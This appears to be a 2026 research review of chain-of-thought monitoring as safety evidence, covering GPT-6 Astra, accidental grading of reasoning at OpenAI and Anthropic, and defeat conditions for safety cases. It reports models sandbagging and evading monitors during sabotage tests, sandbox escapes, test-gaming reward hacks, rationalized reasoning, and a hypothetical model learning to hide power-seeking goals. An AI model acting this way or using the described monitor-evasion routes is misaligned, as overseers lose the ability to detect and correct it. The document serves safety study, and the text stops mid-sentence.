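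The researchers tested 13 models, and the leading ones scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often detected that they were breaking the instruction but continued to break it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised scores only slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning lowered scores. One small open model's score fell more than tenfold during training.

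These results supported the safety case only indirectly, because following a harmless instruction about lowercase letters is different from hiding a plan. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it didn't know why controllability was low. It promised to keep reporting controllability as an early warning, and that warning came six months later.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial drop in chain-of-thought monitorability and a large rise in controllability. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so the company compared models on chains of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens).

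| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, the researchers asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models not to reason about the question. The two older models wrote a guess anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. A model can answer this question from memory, so the example shows control over the text rather than hidden reasoning.

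A high overall score for control can mislead because it combines abilities that affect monitoring differently. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared types of control across twelve models and found that the ability to add words or change the style was mostly associated with better monitorability, while only the ability to leave things out was sometimes associated with worse. Astra's improvement can't be limited to adding words or changing style, though, because OpenAI saw it in all eight types of instruction it tested, including avoiding relevant words.

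Controllability had fallen during reinforcement learning in the March experiment but rose in Astra, and the cause is unclear. OpenAI is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture didn't cause the increase, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, though it has been wrong about such grading before. The increase correlated with Astra's growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning.

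To measure ordinary monitorability, OpenAI used its December 2025 evaluations and changed what the monitor could read. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

| What the monitor reads | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
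| Actions and outputs | Higher |
| Everything | Significantly lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, and more often almost nothing, which left less for the monitor to find. In several environments the gap largely closed when Astra wrote longer reasoning. That fits the distinction between computation and rationalization, since a model that skips the written steps presumably didn't need them.

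The gap remained even for long chains in two environments. One involves destructive actions, and in the other a patient's opinion can influence the model's answers to health questions. The added information changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed independent of that information. Turpin and colleagues described much the same thing in 2023.

The higher scores in the second row are partly good news, because on some questions Astra's final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. But in one sabotage test, Astra scored better only because it was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at concealing what it had done.

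### How much can Astra do without writing?

The first statement in Schulz's safety case depends on what a model can do without written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more without it than earlier models could. OpenAI also cited AISI tests suggesting that the length of task a model completes half the time without written reasoning (its time horizon) may have grown about tenfold.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post by outside researchers, puts the model's time horizon without chain of thought between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. They had estimated 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

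The estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, and the researchers had too few long tasks to find its limit. So they added ten imaginary sets, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. That assumption is plausible, but it lowered the central estimate from two and a half hours to about 19 minutes.

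Even a precise time horizon wouldn't be a safe limit, because by definition the model succeeds half the time at that length. On the researchers' fitted curve, Astra's success rate is 80% for tasks of about 1.5 minutes and 50% at 19 minutes. The curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so it must reach 20% at

19 × (19 / 1.5) ≈ 240 minutes,

or about four hours. The researchers had assumed no success at all on tasks of that length, so this isn't a realistic estimate of what Astra can do. It shows how poorly the data locate the point where success becomes rare, which is the point a safety case needs.

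The limit also depends on the task. For Astra, it was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics but only about a minute and a half on sudoku. A developer therefore can't assume that every dangerous task above an average time horizon is out of reach. It has to test the dangerous tasks themselves thoroughly. When the researchers gave Astra meaningless filler text to process before it answered, its score on the mathematics problems rose by as much as 12 percentage points, so a test without filler text would have understated what the model could do.

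### What OpenAI still claims

OpenAI responded by narrowing its claim. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, but that this risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". The system card describes these more specifically as harmful tasks that a model can complete without a chain of thought. The narrower claim would then be that if a harmful task requires written reasoning, Astra probably can't hide that reasoning from a monitor.

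OpenAI narrowed its claim. It no longer expected the chain of thought to reveal misbehaviour in general, only misbehaviour that required the model to reason. It had some evidence for the narrower claim, because it found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside text about something else. The smaller gap for long chains of thought also supports this claim.

But OpenAI's main evidence is that it looked for an ability and didn't find it, so the claim depends on how good the search was. OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra, when prompted, can sandbag without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect this. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra held back on the tests of hidden reasoning, and Astra had been instructed to sandbag in every confirmed case. Still, OpenAI's own results make it harder to defend the assumption that Astra was trying on those tests.

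The narrower claim also excludes some serious risks, most clearly sandbagging. A model can give a wrong answer without an elaborate plan, and OpenAI says that a monitor that sees only actions can have difficulty telling deliberate failure from lack of ability. The claim would therefore offer little protection if Astra deliberately underperformed in safety research.

It is also hard to say which tasks require written reasoning, because that depends on what the model already has. OpenAI tested this in a copy of its own systems. It gave Astra a coding job and a secret instruction to commit sabotage, such as switching off monitoring. In one of the test's two versions, Astra also received step-by-step instructions for the sabotage. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought, particularly when it had the instructions and when it reasoned less.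 With the instructions, Astra had less to write down because someone else had done the planning. A task that requires reasoning when the model starts without a plan may not require it when the plan comes from a user, a web page or another model.

Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better. Astra almost never evaded a monitor that read everything and allowed many false alarms. With the system OpenAI uses, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest level of alert, which pages the security team. So the evidence for monitoring as a whole is stronger than the evidence for reading chains of thought, but the best result came from a specialised monitor built for the test.

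A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* pointed out that a model working on a task for hours could repeatedly do several minutes of silent planning. Another replied that up to an hour of silent thought isn't enough for serious long-term planning if the monitors are good. The disagreement depends on whether a model can carry the results of its silent thinking from one moment to the next without leaving something readable, which can't be determined by testing it on single questions.

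The narrower claim covers fewer tasks as models improve, even if it stays true. Suppose a harmful task takes a skilled person twenty minutes, and a model can do it only by writing out its reasoning. The claim covers that task until a later model can do it silently. The outside estimates put the time horizon without written reasoning at about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and perhaps 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, so the claim probably no longer covers most tasks between those lengths.

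### What the release of Astra rested on instead

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the company relied more on trustworthiness as its evidence for control got weaker.

Some of the evidence for better alignment comes from models' actions, which graders can see without reading the chain of thought. In one test, models faced extremely difficult hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a server outside their assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the server in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did.

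Other evidence is less independent of the chain of thought. OpenAI simulated how Astra would behave on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found 34 serious cases of misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It identified these cases by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's chains of thought are less likely to contain incriminating information, so some of the apparent improvement could come from worse detection. If Astra had misbehaved exactly as often as its predecessor, the monitor would have had to miss about 53% of the cases it would previously have caught. The monitorability results don't show a loss that large on this kind of work, but they make the comparison less reliable than it looks.

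Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist gave three reasons why the company could rely less and less on this kind of monitoring (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). First, models are getting better without written reasoning, which weakens the first statement in Schulz's safety case. Second, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, which weakens the second statement. Third, the way people use models is changing. OpenAI has tried not to supervise the chain of thought during training, so that models have no incentive to make it look good. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, many of which the company has to supervise, and the boundary between reasoning and messages is becoming less clear.

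### Evidence since September

Later work suggests that Astra was part of a trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied where the changes come from. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing. Some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

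This is worse for the safety case than a fault in one model would have been. OpenAI could correct a mistake in Astra's training in its next model, but if the loss comes largely from better prediction of text, its cause is something developers are trying to achieve.

AISI reached a similar conclusion on 2 December, after testing several companies' models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were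 also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

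The experiment shows how much protection remains if a developer loses the chain of thought and has to rely on actions alone. Complicated misbehaviour still tends to be detectable, but simple misbehaviour in a weak sandbox often isn't. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically have monitors review both the chain of thought and actions.

Developers may be able to recover some lost monitorability through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to read, and also improved it in ordinary models. But rewarding a model for readable reasoning optimizes the text itself, and Schulz cites several experiments in which training against a monitor taught models to misbehave without mentioning it. The new method aims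 to avoid this, but a developer who used it would need evidence that it had succeeded.

A developer could also choose a model that needs to write out more of its reasoning. In its 2025 experiments, OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could often match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computation and slightly reduces ability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The tradeoff makes sense under the narrower claim, because a smaller model can do less without written reasoning and so needs it for more of the dangerous tasks.

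## What happens when a developer finds that a stated assumption was false?

As with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had tried to keep training pressure off the chains of thought of earlier models, but in 2026 it discovered that it had sometimes failed. OpenAI had checked this assumption directly, so nobody had to work out which of several assumptions was false. It was harder to tell how much the error had changed the models and what the company could still claim about them.

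### Graders that could read the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes partly from a grader, another language model that reads each attempt and scores it. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some of the graders OpenAI used to train its recent models could see those models' chains of thought.

Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. The model writes in its chain of thought that it can't find the bug, so it will make the program recognise the tests and print the expected answers. A grader that sees only the code may miss the trick. A grader that also sees the reasoning will probably notice and give a low score. The model can then earn a higher score by fixing the bug or by cheating without writing about it, and training could strengthen either habit.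 This can happen even if nobody tells the grader to judge the reasoning.

OpenAI found the error after building a system to detect this kind of training automatically and running it on past training runs. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts, including reasoning and actions) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The error also affected GPT-5.4 Instant. Redwood Research names no other models, but doesn't say the list is complete.

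### Anthropic's leaks

Anthropic had already disclosed a similar error. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, reports that the code computing rewards for Claude Mythos Preview had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected only office tasks, tasks in which the model uses a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic didn't say how much.

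In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave new estimates, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*:

| Model | Episodes with leaked reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These estimates count episodes that Anthropic actually trained on, which may be why the estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than it was in April. Anthropic also admitted that it found more such leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

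Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, written after the April disclosure, lists two earlier incidents. One was a separate error in training Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01% of samples but came near the end of training. The other involved Claude Opus 4 and apparently happened because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid training on reasoning.

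Redwood Research thinks someone could have caught the 8% leak by inspecting exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. The chance that such a sample contains at least one leak is

1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%.

It would be about 78% for a leak the size of OpenAI's, but only about 1% for one affecting 0.01% of episodes. An automated check could cover far more episodes. It would change only the chain of thought in each episode and test whether the reward changed.

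In the same post, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" at keeping its models' reasoning out of the training signal. OpenAI's disclosure came later, and until then outsiders could not tell whether the company had avoided the mistake or had not yet found it.

The leak did limited damage to Anthropic's safety argument because the argument relied on only a weak claim about the chain of thought. Anthropic had already conceded that reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. It claimed only that if Mythos Preview doesn't legibly discuss a topic, it probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it.

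But the leak may have weakened even this narrower claim. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so we can't tell from the higher score alone how much of the increase came from the leak. In April, Anthropic thought it plausible but uncertain that the leak had affected the model's ability to keep secrets. By August, according to thezvi, the company believed that the leak had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, though it saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful.

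### OpenAI's evidence that monitorability survived

OpenAI concluded that its error probably had no substantial effect. It first compared the grader with one that couldn't see the model's chain of thought. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access to the chain of thought and had slightly different instructions. This suggests that seeing the chain of thought hardly changed the grader's scores, so the model had little to gain by changing what it wrote there.

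To assess the effect, OpenAI tracked its monitorability score over the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly level. It also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the code for computing the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so other developers can apply the same measure to their own models.

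Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. As a made-up example, if news of the error had raised someone's estimate of the risk from 1% to 2%, the evidence would bring it down to 1.2%.

The two lines of evidence together make a large effect unlikely. A grader that often punished incriminating reasoning would have given noticeably different scores, and a model that had learned to hide most of its reasoning would have scored worse on monitorability. But a small effect on the grader could be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between graders. Redwood Research thinks two graders with slightly different instructions might plausibly disagree 3% of the time, in which case the comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the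 scores.

### A scenario the evidence can't exclude

Redwood Research describes how a small effect could still matter. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had power-seeking goals and mentioned them in 0.1% of the trajectories that went to the affected grader. If the grader marked those trajectories down and treated all others normally, the model could learn during training to stop mentioning its goals, while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same.

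Neither line of evidence would reveal this. The grader's scores would change too rarely for the comparison to detect, and the monitorability tests would give the same results because they don't check for occasional remarks about the model's goals.

The share of all trajectories that taught the model this lesson would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 67,000. The review prints 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. That is the answer for 1% instead of 0.1%, and a footnote in the review does use 1%, so the number may be a leftover from another version of the calculation.

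Even the corrected share could be a lot of training. OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive, but Redwood Research suggests that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. On that guess, the affected trajectories would contain

1.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 10¹³ = 1.5 × 10⁸,

or 150 million tokens. If the average trajectory were 10,000 tokens long, that would be 15,000 trajectories, all of them discouraging the same kind of remark. In this scenario, nothing in the rest of the training rewards the model for making it.

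The reviewer thought that the affected training, even after multiplying by 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, might exceed the total in almost any published study of how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. Correcting the error makes this comparison ten times less favourable to the argument, so it is no longer clear that the comparison holds, and those studies may not show whether the corrected amount is safe.

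Redwood Research also considers a grader that only slightly adjusts its scores in response to the reasoning. It assumes that the effects of weak pressure add up in proportion to its strength. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the total variation in reward, then training on a million trajectories would change the reasoning about as much as training on a hundred where the reasoning alone determined the reward. Simple reinforcement learning with small updates should work roughly like this. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against the assumption, but noted that the companies' own training teams probably know much more.

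One weakness of the scenario is that OpenAI's staff, or the models they use to look for anomalies, may have read enough trajectories to notice if one in a thousand mentioned such goals. The staff told Redwood Research that they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood Research estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the grading suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning things.

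If the scenario were true, monitoring would probably still catch most harmful actions. Redwood Research's post on Anthropic suggests that training on the chain of thought mainly changes what a model chooses to mention, not which tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. If so, a monitor would still see the reasoning that a complicated attack requires. But the developer would lose evidence about the model's character. Never having seen the model mention a dangerous goal would no longer be very reassuring, and the developer might train later models on its outputs without knowing what those outputs were passing on.

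### From no pressure to limited pressure

The safety claim therefore has to change from a yes-or-no statement to one about quantities.

| | Claim about the affected models |
|---|---|
| Before | Training put no direct pressure on their reasoning text. |
| After | Direct pressure on their reasoning text was below some bound, and it had no measured effect on the properties that OpenAI tested. |

A single graded chain of thought is enough to make the first claim false. The second can survive a few mistakes, but the developer has to know how large they were and how much pressure would be harmful. Let *N* be the number of trajectories in training, *p* the share in which the grader could see the reasoning, and *d* the share of those in which seeing it changed the reward. The number of trajectories that put pressure on the reasoning is then

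*N* × *p* × *d*.

The claim is safe for a given property if this number is well below what it would take to damage that property.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, *p* was 1.5%. The comparison between graders limits *d*, though only to about the level of their ordinary disagreement. OpenAI knows *N* but hasn't published it. To estimate the harmful amount, OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on chains of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any of its released models had, and the pressure did not change various properties of the reasoning.

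Redwood Research found this compelling for the properties that OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. But training may change some properties much faster than others. A model might stop mentioning a rare bad intention long before its reasoning became less informative in general. Redwood wanted OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to the one in Redwood's scenario. Until somebody does, the developer should name the properties its new claim covers instead of claiming that monitorability as a whole is intact.

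The bound also has to be an upper bound. The investment site Webull reports that Anthropic called its 2.7% estimate for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a lower bound, and that new controls aim to bring leakage below 0.1%. A lower bound can show that the old assumption was false, but it can't support the new claim, because the true share could be higher. Even 0.1% is not obviously negligible. In a run of ten trillion tokens, graders would still see the reasoning in episodes totalling about ten billion tokens, if those episodes were of average length.

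The word "direct" leaves out other ways training can affect reasoning. Redwood Research notes that rewarding certain outputs can change how a model reasons even if no grader sees the reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains models on outputs from earlier ones, which may pass on a habit of leaving things out. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview, early in its training, learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research thinks these indirect effects could easily matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading.

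### How much should OpenAI's word count for?

Redwood Research's judgement depended heavily on how it treated information that OpenAI hadn't published. It compared three approaches:

| Treatment of missing information | Verdict on OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|
| Assume that it probably supports OpenAI's conclusion. | The case looks very reasonable, and the effect on monitorability was probably minimal. |
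| Judge only the evidence that OpenAI has shown. | The case looks somewhat weaker, because OpenAI says in several places that something is fine without showing why. |
| Assume that OpenAI selects what to report in order to persuade. | The case is not convincing at all. |

For example, OpenAI's staff said they doubted the power-seeking scenario but couldn't explain why. A reader who takes the first approach can count their doubt as some evidence against the scenario. A reader who takes the second sets it aside. A reader who takes the third would also want to know which tests OpenAI ran but didn't report, since even a true result can mislead if the company left out results that pointed the other way.

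The 80% figure comes closest to the second approach. It would have been harder to reach from OpenAI's first draft, which left out information that the reviewer, Redwood Research, considered crucial. After Redwood pointed this out, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. This removed part of the disagreement between a trusting reader and a sceptical one, without either having to change their opinion of OpenAI.

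The remaining disagreement is partly about incentives. Redwood Research had no particular reason to think that OpenAI was hiding bad results, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a much more dangerous model might not want to rely on the company to disclose them. The regulator could require the company to show an independent evaluator the size of the training run and the full comparison between graders, even if neither became public.

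### Did an outside evaluation rely on the false assumption?

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on OpenAI's assurance that no direct training pressure had pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. There is no public evidence that the accidental grading affected that model. Even if it did, the assurance might still be technically true, depending on whether "direct pressure to hide" includes pressure from a grader that wasn't supposed to see the reasoning. An evaluator that wants to rule out such accidents should ask the developer whether any part of the reward depended on the chain of thought, and how it checked.

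Another candidate is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR finished it in March, a month before Anthropic disclosed that the larger leak had affected that model. METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 had a limited ability to reason without revealing it, but criticised the evidence, mainly because Anthropic hadn't measured that ability directly with strong elicitation. The review doesn't mention an assurance that rewards had not depended on the chain of thought, so the April disclosure doesn't contradict anything METR said it had relied on.

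METR had advised Anthropic to set aside some methods of assessing alignment and never optimise against them, so that good results would reflect more than training to pass the assessments. Reading a model's chain of thought can't fully serve as such a method if the chain of thought has also been an input to the reward code.

METR might not have changed its overall verdict if it had known about the leak. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence doesn't depend on the chain of thought. Anthropic also later estimated that the leak for Opus 4.6 was small, at 0.2%.

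No published outside evaluation seems to have relied on an assurance that either company's error clearly contradicts, and no evaluator seems to have revised a published evaluation because of these errors. Later evaluations can take the disclosed leaks into account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But they worked only from Anthropic's report, so they had no independent way to find a leak that the company had missed.

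## Can the findings that would defeat a safety argument be named in advance?

When OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that graders had seen their models' reasoning, each had to decide whether this had happened often enough to matter. Each was judging its own mistake while it had a model to sell. The judgement would have been easier to make, and easier for outsiders to check, if the company had written down beforehand how often would be too often.

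A defeat condition is a finding that a developer names in advance as a reason to withdraw or narrow a claim. Military planners and safety engineers have used similar devices for decades. In 2025, AI researchers listed several developments that would threaten chain-of-thought evidence, and GPT-6 Astra became a test of those lists a year later.

### What a defeat condition needs

The developer in the invented hacking example could write in its safety case, "We will review this claim if serious new evidence emerges." That commits it to little, because the developer decides what is serious. It could instead write, "Every three months, an outside security firm will fine-tune the current model on successful break-ins and run it on ten new simulated networks. If the model gets into any of them, we will withdraw the claim and stop taking new customers within a day."

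The second version has four parts that the first lacks:

- an observable (break-ins by the fine-tuned model)
- a threshold (one break-in)
- someone who looks (the security firm, every three months)
- a stated consequence (no claim and no new customers).

Without a threshold, the developer can call a single break-in a fluke. If nobody has to look for failures, they may never be found. And if there is no consequence, customers can go on using the model even after everyone agrees that the claim has failed.

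The developer has to fix these details before the result comes in, because people can nearly always find a reason to discount an unwelcome result afterwards. The pupil in Lakatos's classroom could dismiss the hollow cube as a monster because the class had not agreed on what a polyhedron was. If a developer can decide after each result whether it counts, its claim may survive anything. The claim then survives with probability 1 whether it is true or false, and the measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss comes to

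(1 − 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.

So the claim's survival is no evidence for it. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that a condition fixed in advance would let a true claim survive with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.2. The measure is 0.75 / 1.15, or about 0.65. A true claim would still fail 5% of the time. The developer can allow for this by permitting a repeat test, as long as it also fixes the rules for the repeat in advance.

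### Where the idea comes from

James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a planning method for the US Army and described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). The planner lists the assumptions behind a plan and picks out the load-bearing ones, whose failure would force significant changes. For each load-bearing assumption that could fail during the plan's lifetime, the planner names a signpost, an event or threshold showing that the assumption has become more vulnerable. The planner also chooses shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. A developer that relies on chains of thought could hide them from graders as a shaping action and build monitors that work without them as a hedging action.

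Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, applied this approach to accidents in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management through Leading Indicators* (2015). Investigators often find warning signs that preceded an accident, but these are much easier to recognise in hindsight. Leveson argued that engineers should derive warning signs from the assumptions behind the particular system. She said they should also record how and when somebody will check each assumption, and what that person will do if it no longer holds.

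UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, connects such measurements to the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its cars keep a safe distance from pedestrians, but the cars record more close passes than the threshold allows. The claim has failed even if nobody was hurt, and the manufacturer has to fix the car or revise the argument.

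Eliminative argumentation helps a developer decide which defeat conditions to write. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute proposed building confidence in a safety case by listing reasons for doubt and eliminating them one at a time. A developer who has eliminated eight of ten doubts reports both numbers. The remaining two are obvious candidates for defeat conditions, since each describes how the claim could be wrong.

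Carmen Cârlan and colleagues brought several of these ideas to AI in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). They proposed a partly automated system that links safety performance indicators to the claims they bear on. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the system identifies the parts of the safety case the developer needs to review. They illustrated it with the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues.

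### One indicator, from assumption to action

The first half of Schulz's safety case is the assumption that a model can't carry out a harmful task without written reasoning. Suppose the easiest harmful task on a developer's list would take a skilled person four hours.

AISI has measured the length of competition mathematics problem that a model solves half the time without written reasoning. OpenAI reports that AISI estimated this time horizon at 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, about 8.6 times as long.

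A threshold of 240 minutes would be too high to give any warning. After another jump of the same size, the next model's time horizon would be

30.9 × 8.6 ≈ 265 minutes.

The developer would go from a model far below the threshold to one above it. To get a warning one model earlier, it should divide the threshold by the largest jump it has seen:

240 / 8.6 ≈ 28 minutes.

GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below this threshold, and Astra is slightly above it.

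Crossing 28 minutes is a signpost that should prompt a better test, because it doesn't show that the assumption is false. The developer could test the model on the actual harmful tasks in simulation, with written reasoning blocked. If the developer wants 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time, it needs about 300 attempts without a success, because a model that succeeded 1% of the time would fail all 300 with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. The defeat condition would be a single success. The developer would then withdraw the claim and keep the model away from work where it could do that kind of harm until the developer had another argument, perhaps one based on monitoring the model's actions.

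The developer also has to decide in advance what to do about doubtful measurements. AISI warned that Astra's result may be too high because some of the problems may have appeared in the model's training data. A developer that wanted to avoid the second round of tests could use this warning to dismiss the result. To prevent this, it could agree beforehand to treat a high result as real until somebody repeats the measurement with new problems.

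As with any capability test, a low result is weaker evidence than a high one, because the model may be sandbagging.

Whoever takes the measurement also needs enough access and time. OpenAI has no plans to offer customers a version of Astra with reasoning turned off. AISI had limited time with the model and didn't finish testing how easily monitors can oversee Astra on longer tasks that involve taking actions.

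### The threats that researchers named in 2025

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues named four developments that could make chains of thought less useful to a monitor:

- **More reinforcement learning.** Models learn readable reasoning from human text. Further training that rewards only correct answers gives them no reason to keep it readable.
- **Direct supervision.** Developers might reward a model for reasoning that is short, inoffensive or in a certain style, and the reasoning might then reflect less of how the model reaches its decisions.
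- **Indirect pressure.** Training a model's answers to look good can change its reasoning too, because the same parameters produce both.
- **New architectures.** A model might be able to do long reasoning internally, without putting any of it into words.

They set no thresholds for these. They noted that researchers didn't yet know how much pressure a chain of thought could take, or how monitorable it had to be for a developer to rely on it.

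Schulz was more precise three months later, when he wrote seven questions for prediction markets, because somebody has to be able to answer such questions eventually. Two are about when leading models will use "neuralese", an informal name for reasoning that doesn't pass through words. A model counts if its architecture lets an internal activation go through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming something discrete, such as a word. It must also be among the best three to five models and in real use. The market has a deadline every six months, starting on 1 January 2026.

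Three other markets concern written reasoning that people can't follow. Schulz sorts such cases by whether a reader can tell that the text contains something they don't understand, and whether they would understand it if the model explained itself as clearly as possible. He calls it steganography if the reader can't tell that something is hidden, drift into a language of the model's own if the reader notices and an explanation would help, and alien reasoning if no explanation would help. He excludes anything a model does only because a prompt asked for it, and anything that doesn't improve its performance.

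In *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?*, where SOTA means state-of-the-art, the estimates moved as follows between October and December 2025:

| Deadline | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 14% | 5% |
| 1 July 2026 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 January 2027 | 28% | 38% |
| 1 July 2027 | 46% | 50% |
| 1 January 2030 | 83% | 87% |

The December figures in this market imply that if no such model had appeared by July 2026, there was about a 21% chance of one in the following six months, since (38 − 22) / (100 − 22) ≈ 0.21. The 13 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released to the public?* (2025) made a similar forecast, with a median date of June 2027 and a one-in-four chance by 18 September 2026. Traders thought alien reasoning less likely. In May 2026, those on Manifold's *By what date will encoded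 reasoning via alien reasoning be demonstrated?* put the chance of a demonstration at 24% by January 2027 and 34% by 2030.

These percentages are weak evidence, because few people traded in Schulz's markets and they used play money. His definitions and dates are more useful, since they require somebody to decide whether a particular event has happened.

### Did Astra use the kind of reasoning that Schulz defined?

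Days before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with a technique called recurrent depth. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, sends it through some of the layers several times before writing anything. If there are *a* layers before the loop, *b* layers in it and *c* after it, and the model goes round *r* times, the number of layers in sequence is

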